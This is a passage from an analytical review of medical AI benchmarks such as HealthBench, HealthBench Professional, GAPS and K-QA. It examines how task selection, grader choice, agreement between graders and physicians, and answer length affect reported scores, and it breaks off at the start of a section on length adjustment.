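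The change of grader and sample did not lower every score, so adding a constant would not correct for it. On 250 of the Hard conversations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 20.5%, compared with 2% in OpenAI's paper. The standard error was 1.7 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

By late 2026 the benchmark had a more basic problem, which was that scores varied little between models. *InclusionMed* (Nie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) chose benchmarks for a new index of medical AI by first running eight models on each candidate. The models ranged from GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to small or older ones such as Qwen3.8 27B and Grok 4.3. It dropped any benchmark on which the standard deviation of their scores was four points or less, and HealthBench was one of these. The standard deviation for the seven models in OpenAI's 2025 results above is about 12 points.

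The models had not reached the top of the scale. Nie and colleagues excluded HealthBench for its narrow spread of scores, not under their separate rule for benchmarks on which the best three models all score at least 85%. Models of very different ability seem to have got similar scores while missing many of the available points. Some of those points may depend on details that one physician thought of and few good answers would include, or on errors by the grader, but the results don't show which.

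### Tasks from clinicians' own work

HealthBench Professional, the successor that Nie and colleagues kept in their index, is built from real conversations between physicians and ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of ChatGPT for medical work. OpenAI chose its 525 tasks from 15,079 candidates.

OpenMFM describes three phases of review. In the first, a physician creates the conversation, writes its rubric and gives a rating from 1 to 7. In the second, another physician independently checks whether the task is realistic and difficult and whether the rubric is sound. In the third, physicians settle remaining ambiguities and confirm the clinical content. At least three physicians examine every task, so the final rubric is less likely to include a criterion that only its author supports.

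HealthBench Professional's rubrics seem to be shorter than HealthBench's. Nie and colleagues counted 2,331 rubric items across all five benchmarks in their index, so its 525 tasks can have no more than about four criteria each on average, compared with almost ten in HealthBench. With so few criteria, one verdict can change an answer's score a lot. About 52% of the items concern medical accuracy, though that figure covers all five benchmarks and is based on different categories from HealthBench's.

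The tasks cover three uses: care consultation (reasoning about diagnosis and treatment), writing (including clinical notes, summaries and messages to patients) and research (finding and combining evidence). *MDIA* (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026) gives the number of tasks for each use, and OpenMFM gives the scores by use.

| Use | Tasks | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
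| Care consultation | 236 | about 51 | 51.0 |
| Medical research | 147 | 58.1 | 67.0 |
| Writing and documentation | 142 | 34.6 | 64.1 |
| All tasks | 525 | 48.1 | 59.0 |

The same model scored 10.9 points higher inside ChatGPT for Clinicians. Writing tasks account for about eight of those points and care consultation for almost none, so a hospital that wanted help with diagnosis would learn little from the overall gain.

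The scoring formula is HealthBench's, with the deduction for long answers applied afterwards, and the main comparisons average eight answers per task.

### Selection against one company's models

OpenAI picked many of the tasks because its recent models had done badly on them. Difficult tasks are about 3.5 times as common in the benchmark as in the candidate pool. By Cruz and Rey-Blanco's count, 269 of the 525 tasks (51%) are difficult, so the share in the pool must have been near 15%. Physicians who were trying to make the model fail produced 191 of the tasks (36%).

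This lowers every score by an amount that depends on the mix of typical and difficult tasks. One example is MDIA, a system from Cruz and Rey-Blanco's company TietAI that coordinates several AI agents. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader, an earlier version scored 76.4 on typical tasks, 56.1 on difficult ones and 66.0 overall. If difficult tasks had made up 15% of the benchmark, as they do in the pool, the same answers would have scored about 73 overall.

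The selection can also distort comparisons between companies' models. Suppose models A and B each fail 150 of 1,000 tasks, but only 60 of the failures are the same. A developer builds a test from the 150 tasks that A failed and 150 that it passed, so A scores 50%. B fails 60 tasks in the first group and about 16 in the second, so it scores about 75%. The two models are equally good on the full pool, and the gap arises only because the developer selected tasks based on A's failures.

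HealthBench Professional's difficulty ratings reflect how OpenAI's models performed, which OpenMFM lists among the benchmark's limitations. This puts OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, so on this count their lead at launch is more impressive than it looks. Other features could help them, however. The grader, GPT-5.4, comes from OpenAI, and earlier replies in the conversations come from ChatGPT for Clinicians, so a model that writes in a similar way may continue them more naturally. Nobody has measured the net effect.

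Luck also complicates comparisons over time. A model's answers vary between attempts, so some tasks probably counted as difficult only because the model happened to answer badly once. The same model would do better on those tasks on a second attempt without having improved, and a newer model could gain a few points over its predecessor's original answers for the same reason.

*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) screened its Chinese benchmark with DeepSeek V3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, removing cases on which the models' answers scored above 50% in total. Using models from three companies spreads the handicap more evenly but doesn't remove it, and the absolute scores still depend on the cutoff. The best of the eleven models tested met 52.1% of the criteria.

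A score of 59 on HealthBench Professional is the percentage of points earned on a deliberately hard set of tasks. Some of those points are for helpful details that a safe answer can leave out, so the score doesn't mean that 41% of the answers were bad. Digital Watch's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Clinicians and HealthBench Professional* reports OpenAI's statement that physicians rated 99.6% of ChatGPT for Clinicians' responses in another test as safe and accurate. Both figures can be correct because that test used a pass mark that most answers should reach. Neither figure is an error rate for ordinary clinical use.

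### Scores on HealthBench Professional

Cruz and Rey-Blanco reproduce the scores that OpenAI published in April 2026. ChatGPT for Clinicians scored highest at 59.0. OpenAI's plain models came well below it, with 48.1 for GPT-5.4, 46.2 for GPT-5 and 45.9 for GPT-5.2. Among other companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 47.0, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 43.8 and Grok 4.20 at 36.1. Physicians' own answers scored 43.7. In May, MDIA, which uses Google's Gemini models, scored 62.7 with the same grader. Cruz and Rey-Blanco treat its lead over ChatGPT for Clinicians as uncertain because MDIA's score had a standard error of about 2.3 points and OpenAI had not published a standard error for ChatGPT for Clinicians.

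Newer models score well above the April results. Nie and colleagues tested 22 models in autumn 2026 and report HealthBench Professional scores by category, using four sets of categories. Each task has exactly one label from each set, so a model's overall score must lie between its lowest and highest category scores in every set. Combining these limits gives a fairly narrow range for each model's overall score.

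| Model | Overall score must lie between |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.1 and 72.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.4 and 72.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.4 and 67.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.5 and 64.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53.8 and 64.2 |

Even at the bottom of its range, GPT-6 Astra scores 13 points higher than plain GPT-5.4. Different settings could account for some of the gain. OpenMFM reports that raising GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest level tested added 5.6 to 7.3 points, about half of the smallest possible gap.

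Among the ten models with the highest overall index scores, scores on safety and ethics tasks ranged from 21.0 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to 62.5 for GPT-6 Astra. Each of the ten scored highest on communication with patients, where the median was 69.1. Medical calculation had the lowest median, 47.0.

Test software can also change a score. In 115 of the tasks (22%), the user sends a follow-up message, such as a request for a table of permitted foods after a question about the FODMAP diet. Cruz and Rey-Blanco found that a standard test program passed on only the last message, so the model received the request for a table but not the name of the diet. Sending the whole conversation raised their system's score by about six points. Since only these tasks were affected, their average gain must have been nearly 30 points. Cruz and Rey-Blanco could not find out which method OpenAI had used, so comparisons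 between OpenAI's scores and those of its rivals may be off by several points in either direction.

### Points without a stated reason

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) object in *GAPS* that HealthBench's criteria rest on the judgement of the people who wrote them, a weakness that better test software cannot fix. A rubric does not explain why one item is worth more than another or link its items to guidelines or trials. The rubrics for two conversations about the same disease may therefore apply different standards, and a reader cannot check whether the evidence supports the "correct" answer. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a related argument that relying on expert opinion instead of guidelines may increase disagreement between physicians.

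MDIA's failures show how much a score can depend on one physician's idea of a good answer. The system scored zero on 80 of the 525 tasks. Cruz and Rey-Blanco attribute 62.8% of such cases to specific knowledge that the rubric required and the model did not supply. Their examples include a scoring system for surgical patients and a 2004 meta-analysis of tube feeding. One specialist may well expect a colleague to know that paper, but another might give excellent advice without it.

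The objection is strongest for criteria about medical facts. If a rubric rewards recommending a certain drug, someone should be able to say which guideline supports it. The objection is weaker for much of the rest, and two thirds of HealthBench's criteria concern something other than accuracy. A clinical trial can't determine, for example, how many points a reply should earn for acknowledging a patient's fear of needles. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models classify the content of the consensus criteria, and by majority vote about 70% of it was normative, meaning that it expressed a judgement about what a reply should be like. The models agreed only moderately, but much of the content of these rubrics clearly consists of values that somebody has to choose.

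Review by three physicians, as in HealthBench Professional, should remove many personal quirks, but it doesn't record the evidence behind their judgments. All three can share an outdated belief, and a later reader would have no citation to check.

### Deriving the criteria from a guideline

Chen and colleagues generate rubrics automatically, starting from a clinical guideline, instead of having a physician write them. Their first version uses the guideline on non-small cell lung cancer from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, a group of US cancer centres. The software collects the papers the guideline cites, then follows their references two levels further. It then freezes the collection so that every later step uses the same evidence.

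Language models generate questions at four levels: recalling a fact, explaining it, deciding on treatment for a described patient, and reasoning where evidence is lacking. One of the easiest questions is about the follow-up interval for a certain lung nodule, and one of the hardest is about managing such a nodule in the second trimester of pregnancy, which the guideline does not address.

For each question, an AI agent specifies the relevant patients, treatment, alternative and outcome. It searches guidelines first, then systematic reviews, then randomized trials and finally weaker studies. If it finds too little, it widens the search, for example to a broader group of patients, while keeping any detail that matters for safety. It drafts an answer, notes how certain the evidence is and turns the draft into criteria with citations. Positive criteria are must-have, should-have or nice-to-have.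 Negative criteria range from slips that leave the advice unchanged to errors that could kill a patient.

The score starts from the same fraction as HealthBench's, with two changes. Each answer's score stays between 0 and 1, and any critical error sets it to zero:

score = 0 if the answer contains a critical error; otherwise (credit − penalties) / total possible credit, limited to the range from 0 to 1

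In HealthBench, an answer that earns all 40 possible points and then loses 10 for a dangerous recommendation still scores 75%, whereas in GAPS it scores zero. The GAPS rule doesn't depend on guidelines, so a physician-written benchmark could adopt it too.

The published set has 92 questions and 1,691 criteria, about 18 per question. GPT-5 scored 0.72 on factual questions, 0.70 on explanations, 0.68 on treatment decisions and 0.45 on questions where the evidence was incomplete. Every other model scored below 0.35 on the questions with incomplete evidence. Because the criteria depend on a question's clinical content and not its exact wording, Chen and colleagues could change a question and reuse its rubric. When they inserted a false premise into treatment questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 0.62 to 0.33.

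Citations would also help with outdated reference answers, a problem that K-QA has. When a guideline changes, a benchmark's maintainers could find the criteria that cite the old recommendation. In HealthBench, they would have to reread the rubrics to find them.

### What guideline-derived criteria give up

The most obvious loss is breadth. Chen and colleagues use one cancer guideline and 92 single questions, while HealthBench has 5,000 conversations in 49 languages. They say their method extends to other specialties, but a guideline contains little about whether a frightened patient will understand the reply, or when to ask a question before answering. A US guideline may also recommend scans or drugs that a rural clinic elsewhere doesn't have, and HealthBench's largest theme is about such differences.

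Physicians also no longer write the criteria. Five senior clinicians agreed with the automated grader on 90% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.77, but this tested only the grading. A grader can perfectly apply a criterion that misreads the guideline. Clinicians also compared the generated questions with ones that people had written and preferred the generated version more than half the time, but this did not check the rubrics either. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that human validation remains essential. Nie and colleagues go further and exclude any benchmark generated entirely by AI.

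The criteria are least tied to evidence in the cases where doctors most need judgement. The procedure discards patient cases that the collected evidence does not support at all. For cases with partial support, the agent has to extrapolate, so its criteria rest on a language model's judgement rather than a physician's. The results are also fragile because only seven questions are at this level. Claude Opus 4 triggered 25% of the critical-error criteria on these questions, compared with 3.3% on factual questions. Going by the average number of such criteria per question, that 25% is four out of 16.

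Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the five models tested, also wrote the patient cases for the two harder levels and judged how well the evidence supported them.

GAPS still requires some arbitrary choices about weights, because a guideline can establish that a drug is the recommended treatment but not how many nice-to-have details are worth as much as one must-have. Chen and colleagues chose one weight per tier, which is more consistent than letting each physician choose. They also deduct a little for any passage that matches none of the positive criteria, so a useful remark that the agent didn't foresee would lose marks rather than earning none, as it would in HealthBench.

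ClinConsensus had physicians write the criteria for each case with reference to guidelines and local practice, and other physicians reviewed every case. This keeps a doctor responsible for each item while giving the medical content a source outside that doctor's opinion. Zheng and colleagues gave every case 30 criteria of equal weight, so they did not have to decide how many points each was worth. As a result, failing to mention a dangerous drug interaction lowers the score no more than a lapse in tone. They acknowledge that equal weights do not reflect how serious an error is, and leave weights and penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

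## How well graders agree with physicians, and physicians with each other

Even when physicians write every statement and criterion in a benchmark, a language model is usually used to grade answers against them, so good criteria are of little use if the model often misapplies them.

To validate a grader, researchers have physicians and the grader judge the same items in a sample of answers. They compare how often the grader agrees with the physicians with how often the physicians agree with each other. The second figure matters because a grader cannot match both physicians when they disagree. The result also depends on whose verdict counts as the standard and which items are in the sample.

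### GPT-4 against three physicians

Manes and colleagues picked 50 questions at random, each with an answer from one of the models they tested. Three physicians labelled the 402 statements for those questions as entailed, contradicted or neutral, and GPT-4 did the same. GPT-4 matched the physicians' majority label on 83.0% of statements, while pairs of physicians matched each other on 83.2%. The researchers conclude that GPT-4 can perform comparably to human annotators.

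The two percentages are not directly comparable, because one measures GPT-4's agreement with the physicians' majority and the other measures agreement between pairs of physicians. If at least two of the three physicians always chose the same label, their pairwise agreement implies that they were unanimous on about 75% of statements and split two to one on the rest. Physicians would then have matched the majority about 92% of the time on average, nine points more often than GPT-4. This figure is inflated because each physician's own vote helped form the majority. GPT-4's agreement with individual physicians could have been anywhere from 75% to 86%, depending on how many of its disagreements with the majority were on unanimous statements.

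The overall agreement of 83% is also weak evidence that GPT-4 measures the hallucination rate accurately. GPT-4 differed from the majority on about 68 of the 402 statements. It judged that the tested models contradicted between 2% and 7% of statements, so a typical sample of that size would include fewer than 30 contradictions. GPT-4 could have misjudged all of them and still reached 83%.

### A small model tested on sentence pairs

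Jeong and colleagues used BioBERT instead of GPT-3.5-turbo as MedLFQA's grader, to avoid paying for calls to a commercial model. They trained it on three collections of text pairs labelled for entailment and report its accuracy on the collections' test sets in an appendix.

| Test set | BioBERT | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, matched | 89.3% | 69.4% |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 88.8% | 69.3% |
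| SNLI | 89.2% | 65.7% |
| MedNLI (clinical text) | 85.5% | 59.2% |

BioBERT had an advantage because it was trained on other examples from the same collections. The test also doesn't include GPT-4, which K-QA uses as its grader, or any physicians' verdicts on MedLFQA answers. Most of the texts in these collections are single sentences, but MedLFQA's grader has to compare a statement with a whole answer.

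That difference probably matters. About a third of the pairs in such collections are neutral, so a model that never output "neutral" could not score much above 67%. BioBERT must therefore recognize neutral pairs when the texts are short, but it seems to have labeled hardly any pairs neutral on MedLFQA's long answers. Either BioBERT classifies paragraphs poorly or the scoring code mishandles its output. The appendix test could not have revealed either problem, but a physician's labels on a hundred MedLFQA statements probably would have.

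### Why HealthBench reports macro F1

HealthBench's validation data are much larger. Borgohain and Mariathas count 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one answer judged on one criterion. The physicians chose "met" 77% of the time. OpenAI reports a macro F1 of 0.709 for GPT-4.1, the benchmark's grader.

Two physicians agree on only about 78% of cases, so a program that always chose "met" would agree with a physician almost as often as a second physician does. But its F1 for "not met" would be zero, which lowers its macro F1 to about 0.44.

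The table compares four graders. Apart from GPT-4.1's macro F1, the figures are estimates based on the share of labels that were "met" (77%) and how often pairs of physicians disagreed (22%). The estimate of GPT-4.1's agreement also assumes that it chose "met" as often as the physicians did.

| Grader | Agreement with a physician's label | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always "met" | 77% | 0.44 |
| "Met" at random, 77% of the time | 65% | 0.50 |
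| A second physician | 78% | 0.69 |
| GPT-4.1 | about 79% | 0.709 |

GPT-4.1 therefore did about as well as a second physician, but neither did especially well. When two graders choose "met" equally often, macro F1 equals (1 + kappa) / 2, so 0.709 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.42. The physicians' macro F1 ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 across themes, or a kappa of roughly 0.14 to 0.46.

The validation covers only the 34 consensus criteria, so the figure of 0.709 doesn't measure agreement on the criteria written for single conversations, which largely account for the differences between models. Those criteria may be easier to grade, because "mentions that Macrobid is unsuitable in late pregnancy" leaves less to interpretation than a general criterion about hedging. They may be harder, because no second physician had to agree that they were clear.

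### Where physicians split

Physicians gave different verdicts on 22.5% of the cases. Disagreement on this scale is common in medicine. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists' readings of breast biopsies matched the reference diagnosis 75.3% of the time overall and 48% of the time for borderline abnormalities.

Differences in strictness among physicians seem to explain little of their disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas coded each label as 1 for "met" or 0 for "not met" and estimated how much of the variance was associated with the physician and how much with the criterion. The physician's identity accounted for 2.4%. A physician one standard deviation more lenient than average would choose "met" about 82% of the time instead of 76%. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians reduced the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

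The criterion explained 15.8% of the variance in labels, since answers satisfy some criteria far more often than others. It explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed, depending on the method. Medical specialty also made little difference. Physicians disagreed on 20.8% of family medicine cases and 24.1% of emergency medicine cases, and none of the 300 pairs of specialties differed significantly. A model that used the wording and length of the criterion and the answer predicted disagreement only slightly better than chance.

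Missing information had a clearer effect. The table groups part of the data by the uncertainty labels physicians agreed on for each conversation.

| Type of uncertainty | Cases | Physicians split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

The odds that physicians disagreed were 2.55 times as high when information was missing or ambiguous, but almost unchanged when there was genuine medical uncertainty (odds ratio 1.01, 95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.25). Experts who agree that the evidence on a treatment is unsettled can also agree that a good reply should say so. But if a patient with muscle pain doesn't mention which drugs she takes, one physician may want the reply to ask before suggesting ibuprofen, while another may accept a suggestion with a warning.

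The missing information may not explain the whole effect, however, because the criteria also differ between conversations. Whether a reply "asks for enough context" may be harder to judge than whether it expresses confidence, and the published comparison does not appear to adjust for this. The type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

Borgohain and Mariathas suggest filling such gaps when designing conversations. That would probably raise agreement, but HealthBench deliberately includes some gaps to test whether a model notices them. Context-seeking cases had the highest rate of disagreement, at 30.0%. More specific criteria, such as one that specifies the question the reply must ask, might reduce disagreement without removing the gaps.

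### Agreement inside the unexplained 81.8%

Borgohain and Mariathas found that 81.8% of the variance remained unexplained after accounting for physicians and criteria. They interpret this residual as "noise" in the physicians' judgement, made up of reactions to particular cases and inconsistency from one occasion to the next. They conclude that disagreement is overwhelmingly case-specific.

The percentage alone cannot support that conclusion, because the statistical model has no term for the case or the answer. Suppose two physicians judge whether each of two replies warns about numbness, and both mark the first as met and the second as not met. They agree completely, but the difference between the replies' labels goes into the residual because neither the physician nor the criterion explains it.

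If the physicians had always agreed, with the same share of "met" labels and the same effect of the criterion, the residual would still have been about 84%. This is because the total variance of yes-or-no labels depends only on the share that are "yes".

The disagreement rate roughly separates the two components. When two labels of 0 or 1 differ 22% of the time, the average variance within a pair is half of that, or 0.11. Differences in physicians' general strictness account for about 0.004 of this, and the other 0.106 comes from physicians judging the same case differently. Subtracting that 0.106 from the residual of 0.148 leaves 0.042 for real differences between cases.

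| Source of variance | As published | With cases separated |
|---|---|---|
| How strict the physician is in general | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Differences between cases on which physicians agree | Part of the 81.8% | About 23% |
| Physicians judging the same case differently | Part of the 81.8% | About 59% |

The correction weakens the claim but does not overturn it, because physicians' reactions to particular cases are still the largest component, far ahead of general strictness. The problem doesn't affect the analyses that used disagreement as the outcome, including the one on missing context.

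It is unclear how much of the 59% reflects stable differences of opinion. No physician judged the same case twice, so a considered disagreement looks the same in the data as a careless click. In another biopsy study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who re-read borderline slides repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. More physicians per case would average out random mistakes, but 94.1% of HealthBench's cases have only two, so most splits are ties.

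### The same answers under a different grader

Changing the grader can change scores even when both graders agree reasonably well with people. The HealthBench reruns with GPT-4o mini had already suggested this, though they also used smaller samples.

In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) trained a family of open medical models and graded them on HealthBench with Google's open model Gemma-4-31B. Their best fully open model scored 49.3%, up from 39.4% before medical training. The same grader produced both scores, so the gain is meaningful within the study, but comparisons with OpenAI's published results are much less safe. Gemma-3-27B, a fairly small model from 2025, scored 55.4% in this study, above OpenAI's figures for o1 (41.8%) and the main GPT-5 model (54.3%). Gemma-4-31B may be lenient or may favour answers from other Gemma models, and long answers may also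 have raised the score. The researchers compared their grader with OpenAI's reported scores for gpt-oss-120b, but this comparison cannot show whether the grader's individual verdicts match those of physicians.

The same study includes a cleaner comparison, in which different graders judged identical answers. It used MOOVE, a platform where clinicians write short patient cases and choose between two models' replies. Three open models judged the replies in place of the clinicians. They agreed with the clinicians at similar rates on pairs where the clinicians had been unanimous, but their judgments of a medical version of EuroLLM-9B were very different.

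| Grader | Kappa with unanimous clinicians | Wins for the medical version over the original (ties count half) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.553 | 34.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.583 | 50.5% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 0.522 | 70.7% |

A developer could therefore report that medical training made the model worse, left it unchanged or improved it, and cite a validated grader for any of these claims. The training answers came from gpt-oss-120b. Muse-Glimmer uses the same chat format as that model, so it may rate answers in that model's style higher. For most of the other models, all three graders agreed on which version was better.

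A newer or stronger model is not necessarily a better grader. GPT-5.6 Sol matched the clinicians on 65.5% of the unanimous pairs, while Gemma-4-31B matched them on 76.4%. HealthBench Professional uses GPT-5.4 as its grader, so GPT-4.1's figure of 0.709 does not establish how reliable that benchmark's grading is.

Sometimes a single criterion causes most of the disagreement between graders. In *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026), AI agents search the medical literature to answer 65 questions about treatments, and a model grades their answers against a rubric based on recent Cochrane reviews. Two grader models from different companies agreed on 94% of verdicts in the main test and 90% in a second set of answers. One penalty deducts four points for citing an irrelevant source, when only 10 to 12 positive points are available. In the second set, one grader applied this penalty to 1% of answers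 and the other to 43%.

In the main test, the first grader's scores were too close to rank any two agents, but the second grader's scores separated three pairs. When Gumus left out the penalty, neither grader's scores separated any pair. It isn't clear which grader was right, because the rubric does not specify whether a relevant but indirect source counts as irrelevant. A third grader applied the penalty to 5% of the answers.

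### GPT-4's two scores on K-QA

K-QA has an even larger discrepancy. Manes and colleagues reported a comprehensiveness of 57.5% for GPT-4, but *Small Language Models Learn Enhanced Reasoning Skills from Medical Textbooks* (Kim, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) reported 81.0%. The second paper used the same 201 questions and formula, and K-QA's grading script and prompt, with gpt-4-1106-preview as the grader.

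| Model | Manes and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 57.5% | 81.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.2% | 71.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 47.6% | 62.4% |

The grader may not account for the whole gap, because the answers had changed too. In K-QA, GPT-4's answers averaged 63 words. Kim and colleagues print a sample answer of about 165 words, on whether the antibiotic Bactrim can cause a yeast infection. A longer answer has more chances to include each must-have statement. The two teams may also have tested different versions of the models.

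Length alone probably doesn't explain the 23.5-point gap. Bard's answers in the original study were longer still, at 242 words on average, but covered only 62.5% of the must-have statements. GPT-3.5 and Mistral also gained about 15 points each, which suggests a cause common to all three models, perhaps a more lenient version of the grader or a prompt that drew out fuller answers. Running both versions of the grader on the same saved answers would distinguish between these explanations. Until someone does, the gap mainly shows that a K-QA score means little without the grader's version, the prompt and the length of the answers.

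### Is it enough to match a second physician?

If GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians as often as they agree with each other, using a physician instead would cost far more without making individual verdicts more reliable. Agreement is similar on other medical benchmarks. Borgohain and Mariathas cite MedHELM, where ratings from a panel of models had a correlation of 0.47 with clinicians' ratings, compared with 0.43 between clinicians.

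Random errors also matter less in an average over thousands of verdicts. Suppose a grader reverses 12% of its verdicts at random. If one model truly meets 70% of the criteria and another 60%, the measured gap shrinks from 10 points to 7.6, but the better model still scores higher.

MOOVE's comparison is fairer than K-QA's because Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues compared both the grader and each clinician with the most common verdict of the other clinicians. On all 1,325 pairs of answers with at least two reviews, Gemma-4-31B had a kappa of 0.361, slightly above the average clinician's 0.309. Its kappa of 0.583 applies only to the 576 pairs on which every clinician agreed, which were presumably easier.

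A grader can still agree with physicians more often than they agree with each other. If it gave the shared verdict whenever two physicians agreed, and matched one of them whenever they split, it would agree with 89% of individual labels. Its macro F1 would be between 0.81 and 0.87, depending on how it handled the splits. GPT-4.1's macro F1 of 0.709 is therefore below the limit set by disagreement between physicians, though Borgohain and Mariathas argue that it probably reflects such a limit rather than a weakness of the model.

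Under the same assumptions as before, GPT-4.1 contradicted about 12% of the verdicts on which two physicians agreed, and a third physician would have contradicted about 14%. The two physicians must have agreed on some of those verdicts by chance, so no real grader would reach the limit, but a grader could still do better than a third physician.

Vague criteria also make the standard easier to meet, because physicians disagree more when applying them. A developer could then report that the grader matches physicians even when it is unclear what the criteria require.

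A more serious objection is that a grader's errors are systematic. HealthBench's physicians differ in what they overlook, so their mistakes partly cancel out. A single model grader tends to make the same mistake in the same situation, and adding questions won't remove it. If it gives higher scores to a certain style, every model that writes in that style benefits. This explains how graders with similar overall agreement could disagree so widely about EuroLLM-9B.

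Overall agreement also counts every verdict equally, while a rubric may give one criterion 10 points and another 1. A grader could judge most criteria well and still miss the rare answer with a dangerous dose. In the MOOVE data, Gemma-4-31B agreed with clinicians least on safety (kappa of 0.311), and the clinicians agreed with each other no better (0.306), so matching their level of agreement is weak evidence that a grader catches the most serious errors.

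A grader that agrees with physicians as well as a second physician does is therefore probably good enough to tell apart models with very different scores, but it is not good enough to rank models a few points apart or to estimate how often a model makes a rare, dangerous mistake. For those purposes, a developer would need results for each criterion, a panel of physicians as the standard, and another grader from an unrelated model family.

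Gumus plans to have physicians judge 52 answers without knowing which model wrote them or what the graders decided. The study will report agreement for each criterion. The grader with the higher macro F1 will become the main one, a rule fixed before any physician grading. The physicians had not begun grading by late November 2026.

Some checks of a grader don't need physicians. When Gumus gave the first grader blank answers to 30 questions, it penalized 14 of them as refusals. He reworded the refusal criterion to require an explicit refusal, and the error disappeared.

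## How answer length changes the score

Even a grader that never made a mistake would tend to give longer answers higher scores. Suppose one model answers the question about muscle pain with 60 words on ibuprofen and rest. Another writes the same 60 words plus 180 more on heat, massage, posture, muscle relaxants and when to see a doctor. The second answer has more chances to earn points, and most scoring methods don't deduct points for the extra length.

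### What extra text earns under each method

When the grader uses reference statements, as in K-QA, the second answer cannot score lower than the first on comprehensiveness, because it entails every statement the first did and may entail a few more, such as the warning about numbness. Bad advice about massage would not add to its hallucination count if the physician never mentioned massage.

The positive points available in a rubric don't change with an answer's length, so added text raises the score whenever it meets another positive criterion. It lowers the score only if it meets a negative criterion, usually because it contains a mistake that a physician anticipated.

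Factual precision is the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports. It does not automatically rise with length, but adding supported claims can raise it without removing any errors. An answer with one false claim among ten scores 90%, while an answer with the same false claim among 40 scores 97.5%, even though the patient reads that false claim in both.

A longer answer can also be more likely to contain an error at the same precision. If each claim has a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others, an answer with 10 claims has a 60% chance of containing no errors, and an answer with 40 claims has a 13% chance. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), a report on the tests of two new ChatGPT models, gives both the percentage of claims with an error and the percentage of answers with at least one.

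Physicians who rate a whole answer can mark it down for being too long, but the Med-PaLM form has only one obvious place to do so, the axis for inaccurate or irrelevant content. Extra detail helps on several other axes. For example, to compare recall, raters saw two answers side by side and chose the one that better showed "mention of a relevant and/or correct fact", and a longer answer usually mentions more facts.

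### Med-PaLM 2 wrote more than twice as much as physicians

On the 140 ordinary questions, Med-PaLM 2's median answer was 794 characters long, compared with 565.5 for Med-PaLM and 337.5 for physicians. Singhal and colleagues caution that the extra length may have improved the model's ratings, both when physicians rated answers alone and when they compared them in pairs. The results fit that explanation, because physicians' answers came out ahead on only one side-by-side axis, inaccurate or irrelevant content, where a short answer has the advantage.

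The physicians who wrote the answers also had little reason to write more. They had unlimited time, but their instructions were to write something useful for a lay reader of average reading comprehension, with no particular patient or clinical situation in mind. A physician trying to be clear to that reader may well stop after three sentences, and a rater looking for omissions will then find them.

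Length is unlikely to explain all the differences in ratings, however. Med-PaLM 2's answers were about 40% longer than Med-PaLM's, yet raters judged Med-PaLM 2's answer to have more inaccurate or irrelevant content in 18.4% of pairs and Med-PaLM's in 21.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. If the extra length were only padding, Med-PaLM 2 should have done worse on this measure.

The two models' answers differed more in length on the adversarial questions, where the median was 964 characters for Med-PaLM 2 and 518 for Med-PaLM. Med-PaLM 2's lead in the ratings was also much larger on these questions. Some of that lead may come from length, but the questions were also harder, and the published medians are not enough to separate the two effects. Raters would need to compare answers of similar length, which researchers could, for example, get by asking both models for about 600 characters.

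Singhal and colleagues add that the best length depends on facts not given in the question. If a patient asks whether some symptoms are worrying, the right reply may be a short request for their medical history rather than a list of every possible cause.

### Bard's long answers on K-QA

Longer answers don't always cover more of the important information. Google's chatbot Bard averaged 242 words per answer on K-QA, nearly three times as many as the physicians' 88.5, but covered only 62.5% of the must-have statements. Manes and colleagues take this as a sign that models have difficulty capturing what physicians consider essential.

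| System | Words per answer | Comprehensiveness | Contradictions per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 63.1 | 57.5% | 23.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 68.4 | 47.6% | 28.4 |
| GPT-4 with retrieval | 89.8 | 52.2% | 22.9 |
| GPT-4 with examples | 132.8 | 67.7% | 25.4 |
| GPT-3.5 with examples and retrieval | 173.2 | 62.9% | 15.4 |
| Bard | 242.1 | 62.5% | 28.4 |

GPT-4 with examples covered more than Bard using just over half as many words. Bard declined to answer 5% of the questions, but this doesn't explain the difference in coverage. Even if all those refusals scored zero, Bard's comprehensiveness on the questions it answered would be about 66%.

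Bard is an exception, though. Across all 13 configurations that Manes and colleagues tested, those with more words per answer tended to be more comprehensive, with a correlation of about 0.6. Part of this correlation may exist because better models or prompts produce answers that are both longer and more complete.

The contradiction counts show that this method penalizes length very little. Bard wrote three and a half times as much as Mistral 7B but had the same number of contradictions. Bard may have been more accurate sentence by sentence, or much of its extra text may have been on subjects that the physicians' statements did not cover.

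### The length adjustment

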